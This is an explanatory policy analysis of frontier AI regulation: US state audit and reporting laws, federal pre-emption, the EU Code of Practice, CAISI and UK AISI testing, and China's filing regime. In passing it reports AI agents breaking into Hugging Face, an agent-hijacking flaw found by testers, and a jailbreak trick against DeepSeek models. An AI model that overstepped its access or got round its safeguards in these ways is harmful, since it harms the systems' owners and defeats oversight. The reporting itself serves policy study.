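California regulates the people who carry out AI audits, under two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems. This framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

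When a state registers auditors, it approves who may inspect a model, but it doesn't license the model for sale. Financial auditing works the same way. A state can strike off a dishonest accountant, but it doesn't approve the products of the companies the accountant audits. Similarly, a developer that fails its audit in Illinois must publish the result and may face a penalty, but it can keep selling the model.

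The California legislature considered a stronger version in a 2025 draft of SB 813. The draft would have let private bodies certify developers and decertify models that failed to meet their requirements, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)*. This was closer to licensing, although private bodies rather than the government would have made the decisions.

California now has rules for auditors, but SB 53 does not require developers to hire one. Much of the demand for auditors may therefore come from elsewhere, including Illinois and the audit promise in the White House accord.

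### Can states do this job?

Speed is the best argument for state laws. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, while Congress has still not passed a comparable law. New York is slower. Its legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about a year and a half before it takes effect.

States can also experiment. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California and gave its new office power to add reporting requirements without new legislation. Illinois then copied the shorter deadline and added audits. If the audits turn out to be useless, other states can leave them out, and the mistake will have done less harm than a national one.

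New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. Neither law lets officials reject it because the model is dangerous, so filing is different from applying for a licence. Developers that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

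Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three state laws share a "core regulatory template", and a company could probably satisfy all three with one framework and the shortest deadline. The laws also allow the states to accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of their own, although Illinois requires the federal rules to include audits too. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, already describe an "emerging patchwork", a stronger phrase than the evidence so far supports. The usual objection to state regulation, that fifty states could produce fifty sets of rules, would become stronger if later states changed the definitions, because a company might then need different tests for each state.

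A more serious problem is expertise. The three laws give state officials summaries and reports, but the officials need skilled staff to notice when a summary is misleading. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the system, which should help with funding, but the states would still have to compete with those developers for staff. Even a register costs money to run, and in 2025 California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

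States also lack access to classified information. California and Illinois can send incident reports to the federal government, but they can't make an intelligence agency tell them which foreign groups are trying to steal a model. A state could therefore accept a company's security plan without knowing about the threat most likely to defeat it. When Newsom signed the auditing bills, he asked for action from "every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

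### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt the state laws, meaning override them with federal law. The main bill in this dispute is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the three state laws gives a state official this power.

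In return, Broadband Breakfast reports, the bill as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the three state laws. If "new" means "later than the federal law", the existing laws would stay in force but no other state could copy them. An earlier draft from June 2026 would have pre-empted state rules for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

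On 19 November Trahan proposed a different arrangement, in which federal law would set a minimum standard. Her outline would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override those that protect them less.

If Congress set a seven-day deadline for incident reports as a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California would have to shorten its deadline from 15 days to seven. If the federal deadline were a ceiling, all three states would have to use it. A floor protects the states' freedom to experiment, but it doesn't give companies the single set of rules that they want from pre-emption. Whole laws are also harder to compare than deadlines. If a state law had stricter audit requirements than the federal law but weaker incident reporting, courts would have to decide which parts of it survived.

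Trahan had not published the new bill text by 26 November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties that apply when a developer's AI systems do much of the work of creating their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

### What the new Congress can change

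After their victory in November, the Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027, choose which bills reach a vote and be able to subpoena AI companies. A ceiling on state laws will be harder to pass. Ted Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, has said he would reject one, and he is drafting a testing and disclosure bill that would set a federal floor. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 in the California Senate, will enter the House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

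Passing a law would be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the Democrats' 56 senators would need four Republicans. President Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With 259 and 56 seats, the Democrats would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Trump could therefore probably block a new regulator, a licence requirement or a federal floor, unless Congress attached it to a bill he wanted to sign. Lawmakers are already trying to attach chip export controls to the annual defence bill.

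A veto would not stop committees from investigating, and it would leave the state laws in place. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. More states may now pass similar laws, because Democrats also won full control of six more state governments and gained the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. If Trump vetoes a federal bill that would replace weak state rules with a national minimum, the companies he wants to protect from regulation may have to comply with more state laws.

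## Standards and government testing institutes

The American state laws leave each developer to decide how safe its models must be. A standard could replace some of those choices with a shared specification, usually written by a committee of companies, academics and officials. Government testing institutes measure what models can do and develop methods that a standard could later adopt. Neither a committee nor an institute can fine a company, so their influence depends on whether someone with more power relies on their work.

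### How a voluntary standard gains force

If a committee published a standard calling for outside experts to test every frontier model before release, developers could initially ignore it without breaking any law.

A legislature can give a standard legal force by referring to it in a statute. Some references are strict, like those in building codes. California's SB 53 is looser. It requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but it doesn't name the standards or require close adherence to them.

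Under a presumption of compliance, the law sets a general duty, such as reducing systemic risk, and officials must presume that a company has met the duty if it follows a recognised standard. The company can choose another method, but it must then show that the method works, which usually costs more than following the standard.

Governments can also require their suppliers to meet a standard, but this only works on companies that want government business. US agencies buy cloud services under a security programme called FedRAMP, and a provider that stops meeting its requirements can lose its authorisation and therefore its federal customers, as Mitch, Malone and colleagues explain in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), a report from the research organisation RAND.

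Finally, a court can use a standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care. If a stolen model helped someone cause harm, the victims could argue that a careful developer would have followed the published security standard. The developer might still be liable even if its rivals ignored the standard too. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them at the time.

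### The EU's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it is based on are compulsory. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The nine chairs and vice-chairs of the safety and security chapter include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They spent nine months on it, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, took part, and the Code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late (Technology's Legal Edge (2025)).

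The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer that signs it to examine each of these models for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must set limits in advance on how much risk it will accept, and it may proceed only if the model stays within them. The code has the same weakness as the state laws, because the developer chooses the limits itself.

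The Code is stricter than the state laws in other respects. A signatory must normally use independent evaluators as well as its own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. If someone steals the model's weights in a serious breach, the signatory must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. The state laws don't require a report in that case.

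The chapter's rules on theft leave room for judgement, though. A signatory must protect its models against insiders, attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers it expects. The company therefore decides whether to expect an attack from a foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies are better placed than most companies to judge that.

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must meet its transparency and copyright duties in other ways. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

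The European Commission says that signing the Code brings a developer less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A developer that refuses to sign still has the same legal duties and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, must demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta, which refused to sign, is therefore still subject to oversight by the AI Office.

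Under the EU AI Act, only developers that follow "harmonised standards", which the EU's official standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are presumed to comply. Until such a standard exists for frontier models, developers that sign the Code of Practice can cite it as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still disagree.

### The late European standards

In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems by 30 April 2025. They missed the deadline and in October 2025 adopted a faster procedure, aiming to deliver the main standards in the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half late. EU lawmakers then postponed the high-risk rules, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

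This delay is a drawback of giving standards legal force. Once companies need a standard to comply with a law, a slow committee can hold up the law. CEN and CENELEC work by consensus among national delegations, whereas nine appointed experts wrote the Code's safety chapter. The Code was written much faster as a result, but a great deal depended on whom the Commission appointed.

### CAISI and its British counterpart

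The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards institute. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body in the British government's science department. The two bodies test many of the same models and have similar legal weaknesses, but the British institute has far more money.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | No statute of its own | No statute of its own |
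| **Annual budget** | $10 million | About £66 million |
| **Staff** | Small, with recent departures | More than 100 technical staff |
| **Access to unreleased models** | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| **Power to stop a release** | None | None |

The British institute's funding and staff figures come from the institute itself. They are consistent with ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

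American lawmakers have begun to address CAISI's weaknesses. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at a July hearing that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come for temporary "tours of duty".

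CAISI has some indirect power because its technical judgement can support an export-control order, as the Anthropic case showed. UK AISI has no comparable partner that has used its findings this way.

### What a published test looks like

In April 2026 UK AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials in several countries. The evaluation included "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could solve any at that level before April 2025.

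A single challenge provides little evidence of whether a model can carry out a long attack, so the institute also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

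The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The results are good evidence that AI hacking had improved quickly, but weaker evidence of how much damage a criminal could do. A regulator setting a release threshold would need evidence of the potential damage, which is much harder to collect.

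Testing methods have to change as models improve. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reports that AISI published technical guidance in October on gaps in how developers evaluate frontier models. An institute can revise such guidance within months, while a formal standard takes years.

### CAISI's agreements and its loss of independence

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers who see only refusals can't tell what the model could do for an attacker who bypasses the safeguards.

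This is an impressive amount of access for an institute that cannot demand any, though the total of 40 doesn't show how thorough the tests were or how many led a developer to change something. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to similar access but, as of September, was not fully equipped to use it.

CAISI's relationship with the White House was less secure. In April, the administration pushed out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had given up equity in Anthropic and moved across the country for the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, attributes the removal to his earlier work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute. Burns had also worked at OpenAI. An institute that turned away everyone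 who had worked at a frontier developer would struggle to hire anyone who understood the models, though a conflict of interest is a reasonable worry when testers have worked for a company they test.

His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that officials had always seen Fall's appointment as temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head in July, and the post still had no permanent holder in November.

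In June, White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments and to take down the May announcement, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

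CAISI still publishes some material. NIST has since issued its guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. In October the company Scale AI published a chemistry test that it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The test has 600 questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone trying to cause harm. Scale tried it on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as dual-use. The data are private so that developers can't train their models on them. That justifies keeping test questions secret, but it doesn't explain why the government would keep the results secret.

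### What changed when "safety" left the names

Both institutes began in 2023 as AI Safety Institutes. Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. It stayed in the science department and continued to rely on voluntary access.

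The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". Yet Tom's Hardware found that the centre's main work, testing frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, stayed largely the same.

CAISI did give more weight to competition with China. Later in 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). A safety institute could have published the same finding, but CAISI also compared the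 models' prices and counted how often they repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives, and Lutnick used the release to declare that "American AI dominates". These additions make the report more useful to trade officials and give outsiders more reason to doubt CAISI's neutrality.

The new names did not make either country's institute a security body. The people who direct an institute and the law that protects it are better signs of securitisation than its name. The larger change in America came a year after the renaming, when White House officials began to control what CAISI could publish. By October 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

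### RAND's options for preventing theft

Mitch and colleagues ask how the United States could make developers protect their models from theft. They studied seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and the AI industry. Of the four options they describe, three enforce a common standard and the fourth is self-regulation with government help.

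| Option | Who takes part | What happens to a company that falls short | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government-enforced standards** | Every high-risk developer | Penalties or suspended operations | High | High |
| **Authorisation for federal use** | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| **Industry certification** | Developers that join | Loss of certification | Medium to low | Low |
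| **Self-regulation with government help** | Developers that choose to cooperate | No formal sanction | Low | Low |

The ratings are the RAND team's judgements. Nobody has tried all four options on AI companies and measured how many models were stolen. The ratings also follow fairly directly from how the options are defined. For example, a compulsory scheme will always score higher on coverage than an optional one, but it could still fail if the regulator wrote poor requirements or had too few inspectors.

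The strongest option, meant partly to stop foreign spies, would give enforcement to a civilian regulator rather than a security agency. The regulator, a new institute inside the Commerce Department, would inspect developers, test their defences by trying to break in, and assign each company to a tier according to its risk.

Under the fourth option, the government would share intelligence with developers, help vet their staff and test their defences. A civilian regulator would nevertheless need this help. Congress could add it to a compulsory scheme in which intelligence agencies supplied information about attackers while the Commerce Department wrote and enforced the rules.

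Federal purchasing is the quickest of the three enforced options to set up, because the executive branch could base it on existing procurement policy without waiting for Congress. It gives officials less control over a developer whose revenue comes mostly from private customers. It would also be harder on smaller companies. RAND reports that many firms with fewer than 50 employees say the government's existing security rules are a serious barrier to federal contracts.

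### Are standards without penalties empty?

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that voluntary testing is no substitute for mandatory government review and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Many supporters of regulation go further and regard voluntary standards as little more than public relations.

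OpenAI has reported acting on findings from two government testing institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, although neither could have fined it for doing nothing. In September 2025 the company reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its products in response to some of them.

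These are OpenAI's own accounts, and it had good reasons to make the changes anyway. Customers don't want a product that strangers can hijack, and the repair was quick. A developer has much less reason to cooperate if an institute finds that a profitable model is too dangerous to release, especially if a rival is about to release something similar. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements" from its agreements without listing them, so outsiders can't check whether any were expensive.

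RAND's case studies suggest that penalties matter even when officials seldom use them. Regulators in other industries mostly give companies time to fix a problem and save punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations, but a company that receives a correction plan knows it can be punished for refusing. If a developer ignores a report from CAISI or UK AISI, the only risk is that the institute might publish its findings.

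Publication can be a strong incentive. The US health department lists every breach of health records that affects more than 500 people on a website often called the "wall of shame", and RAND notes that some organisations may fear this exposure more than a fine. AI developers could likewise fear a bad published test result because of how banks and hospitals that buy their models might react. By stopping CAISI from publishing its assessments, the White House therefore took away the centre's main means of putting pressure on developers.

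## Approval before release: China's registration of generative AI services

In China, a company must complete a government filing before it offers a chatbot to the public. By contrast, CAISI and UK AISI can test a model but can't keep it off the market. China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. They took effect five weeks later.

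### Which services need approval

The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, according to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They don't apply to research or internal use, so a bank can give its staff an AI assistant without a filing, and a laboratory can train a model of any size.

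Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for public-facing services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) explains that China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which cover news feeds and short-video apps, use the same test. The Measures don't define the phrase. Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026), a guide for foreign companies, reads it broadly and lists coding assistants, customer-support tools and AI features in cars among the products that may need approval.

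China's filing requirement therefore depends on a service's audience, whereas the EU and the American states base their requirements on the computing power used to train a model. A weak chatbot with millions of users needs a filing, but a far more capable model that its developer uses only internally does not.

Companies can get approval by two routes. A company that develops, fine-tunes or hosts its own model needs a full filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. A company whose app only sends questions to a model that already has a filing can register with the CAC's local office.

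### From application to launch

Before applying, a company assesses its training data, its model and its safeguards. It then submits the filing through the local cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the filing. After launch, the company must display the model's name and filing number prominently. Officials can inspect the service and make the company explain its training data and algorithms. The company must also report illegal content and users who break the law to the authorities.

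Chinese law calls this a filing (*bei'an*), but it works as a licence because a company that needs one can't lawfully launch without it. The word suggests notification, and the Measures deal with administrative permits in a separate article.

### 2,000 questions and a 90% pass mark

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the tests. It took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because it was written to support the filing process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

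| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful content** | 2,000 | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| **Questions the model should refuse** | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| **Questions the model should answer** | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that declined to discuss Chinese history at all would fail.

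The company must also sample its training data. If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", the company can't use that source. It must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, update it every week, and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

The pass mark for harmful content applies to an average across 31 types of risk. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the most sensitive types, which is 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank. A model could fail every question of one type and still score above 90%. An average would be a poor test for help with biological weapons, where one useful answer could be enough to cause a disaster, though it may be tolerable for insults or inaccurate advice.

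### Political content and dangerous capabilities

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, but also promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine more concern discrimination. The other 14 cover harm to other people's rights, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

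None of the 31 risks explicitly covers weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A question about making a bomb might fall under terrorism, but no test in the standard measures whether a model can break into a network or help a novice grow a pathogen. The standard does require developers to look for hidden backdoors and guard against attacks on the model. These measures do more to protect the service than to protect the public from what the model can do.

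Political content is also easier to test for than help with weapons. An examiner can mark an answer about Taiwan by reading it, but to judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, the examiner needs to know the science and what the person could already find elsewhere.

Chinese officials and experts have paid more attention to frontier risks since 2025. In September 2025, version 2.0 of the country's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The new version also added a principle on preventing loss of control, which a Shanghai researcher quoted by China Daily called a "major leap". China's legislature then added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds that the clause creates no new binding duties for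 developers.

In 2026 a state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its safety benchmark (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). Xi Jinping called in a speech for measures "to forestall loss of control" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). By late September the standards committee behind the filing tests had produced version 3.0 of the framework, and the regulator had flagged biological and loss-of-control risks (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*). These steps suggest where the rules may go, but the binding rule on AI services that took effect in July 2026 deals with human-like companions. Its main restriction is a ban on AI partners for minors (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

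### How many services pass, and how long they wait

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and another 955 apps or features had registered locally, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the number of full filings at 748 at the end of 2025, so the CAC accepted 497 services in the next ten months, more than the 446 it accepted in all of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these figures are not counts of models or companies.

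Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that filings there took two months on average, less than before the city began giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). The figure covers only Beijing and comes from a press conference promoting the city's digital economy.

Apple may have waited much longer. It completed its filing for Apple Intelligence on iPhones on 8 July 2026, under a number that contains the digits 20250616 (etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026)). If those digits are the date of application, the process took almost thirteen months. Apple then needed another registration for tablets and laptops, which it obtained in November (*Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026)).

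The CAC's notices list completed filings and changes to them, but not refusals, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. If a company can correct a failed application and resubmit it, a refusal would look like a delay to outsiders.

Removals are easier to find. A national campaign in 2025 targeted services without filings, among other abuses. By June, platforms working under Shanghai's cyberspace office had taken down more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents (Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*). In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Neither total separates missing filings from other violations. Mondaq finds that penalties nationwide have mostly concerned content and filing, so companies have good reason to take the political tests seriously.

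### Is the Cyberspace Administration a security body?

The CAC is a civilian regulator in that it isn't part of the army, the police or an intelligence service, and it publishes its rules and a list of the services it has approved.

However, the Cyberspace Administration of China is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs, and its website carries both names. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued the Measures, and one of its research institutes helped draft the test standard. Protecting national security is one of the Measures' stated purposes. The Chinese word *ānquán* in the standard's title can mean either "safety" or "security", so the title doesn't show which is meant.

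The CAC is best described as a civilian body with a security mission, because it protects the Party's control of public opinion. It fits poorly in a grid designed around Western governments, where an agency that polices political speech would be exceptional. The signs of securitisation are mixed. The test and its pass marks are public, which makes them more transparent than the NSA's classified benchmark. But the trigger for a filing is vague, which gives officials wide discretion, and the tests focus narrowly on speech, much as the American order focuses on hacking.

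### Western proposals to license frontier AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that capabilities spread quickly. It recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and some way to enforce compliance, such as licensing. It said licensing might be too burdensome for the models of 2023 but could become justified if later models posed severe risks to public safety.

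That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that Congress never enacted. An independent body would have licensed companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have had to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents.

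The idea has returned in the MONITOR bill. If officials did nothing, MONITOR would keep a new model off the market, while the FRONTIER bill would let it go on sale because officials could block a model only in an emergency. A licence therefore makes the public safer when a regulator is slow or unsure, but it also makes the regulator's delays more harmful.

Some Chinese scholars also want licensing based on danger. A model law from a project led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require a licence for high-risk AI activities, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The government hasn't published a draft AI law.

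### Can the harm be undone?

The case for licensing starts from the claim that some harm is irreversible. Fines and recalls work for a faulty toaster because the manufacturer can compensate the owner and fix the next one, but they can't reverse a pandemic. For a similar reason, governments license nuclear reactors before they operate.

Opponents of approval before release can reply that most AI products are easier to withdraw than physical goods. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for every customer at once. A regulator with emergency powers could therefore let models go on sale and order their withdrawal if there was evidence of danger. But this only works if somebody notices the danger before the worst of the harm, which is unlikely when someone secretly uses a model to design a weapon.

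People who agree about everything else can still disagree about licensing, because nobody knows how likely a model is to be dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the delay from licensing costs society $1 billion per model and that one dangerous release would cost $1 trillion. If the tests caught every dangerous model, licensing would be worthwhile when more than one model in 1,000 was that dangerous. If they caught half, the threshold would be one in 500.

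A release licence also doesn't regulate a model before release, so neither it nor China's filing would have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. To prevent that kind of accident, a government would have to license training or internal use, which would intrude much more on research.

### Can tests find the danger?

Licensing also requires tests that separate dangerous models from safe ones. Testers can show that a model is capable of something harmful, but they can't easily rule it out, because someone may later find a better way to prompt the model or connect it to new tools. UK AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company, even after the model had completed a simulated attack. A licence based on weak tests could do harm if customers took it as proof of safety and dropped their own precautions.

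This objection is strong against a permanent licence but weaker against one that a regulator can suspend when new evidence appears, as medicines regulators do. Imperfect tests also catch some dangerous models, and the alternative is usually to rely on the developer's judgement of the same imperfect results.

### Can the state judge the tests?

A regulator that can't understand the evidence will either approve everything or refuse things at random. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions, and that China faces a similar problem. The CAC has processed over a thousand filings, but this doesn't refute the finding about China, because the standard mostly requires officials to count acceptable answers and check company records.

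A regulator can use developers' expertise, but it risks capture, in which it comes to serve the companies it oversees. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft China's test standard. They know how models work, but they benefit if the tests suit their products. Large companies can gain even from strict rules, because the cost of complying weighs more heavily on smaller competitors. A $10 million testing bill would be 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10% for one earning $100 million. Many critics were suspicious of Altman's support for licensing for this reason.

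China's 1,245 filings are evidence that a licensing requirement need not reduce a market to a few companies, although testing for dangerous capabilities would probably cost more than testing for forbidden speech. A legislature could also exempt smaller developers, but it might then miss a dangerous model built by one of them.

A competent and independent regulator could still use its power for the wrong purpose. China's system shows how a safety check can serve censorship, since the company that tests its chatbot must also monitor what users type. A democratic legislature could limit the grounds for refusing a licence and let developers appeal to a court. These protections would have to be in the statute from the start, because a developer may not want to sue a regulator that could refuse its next licence.

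### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. This strengthens the argument from irreversible harm, because the last chance to stop a dangerous model is before its weights are published.

It also makes a national licence easier to avoid. An American law could stop an American company from publishing weights, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company from releasing a similar model online. Licensing might then push users towards foreign models that no American regulator had examined. A licence gives defenders a year to prepare if the best open models are a year behind the best closed ones, but it achieves very little if they are only a week behind.

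China deals with part of this problem by requiring businesses to file when they host a model themselves for the public, even if another company trained it. This requirement covers a company that builds a chatbot on downloaded weights, but not a criminal who runs the same weights at home. The Measures also contain no provision on publishing weights for people abroad.

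## Atomic energy from 1945 to 1974: the choice between military and civilian control

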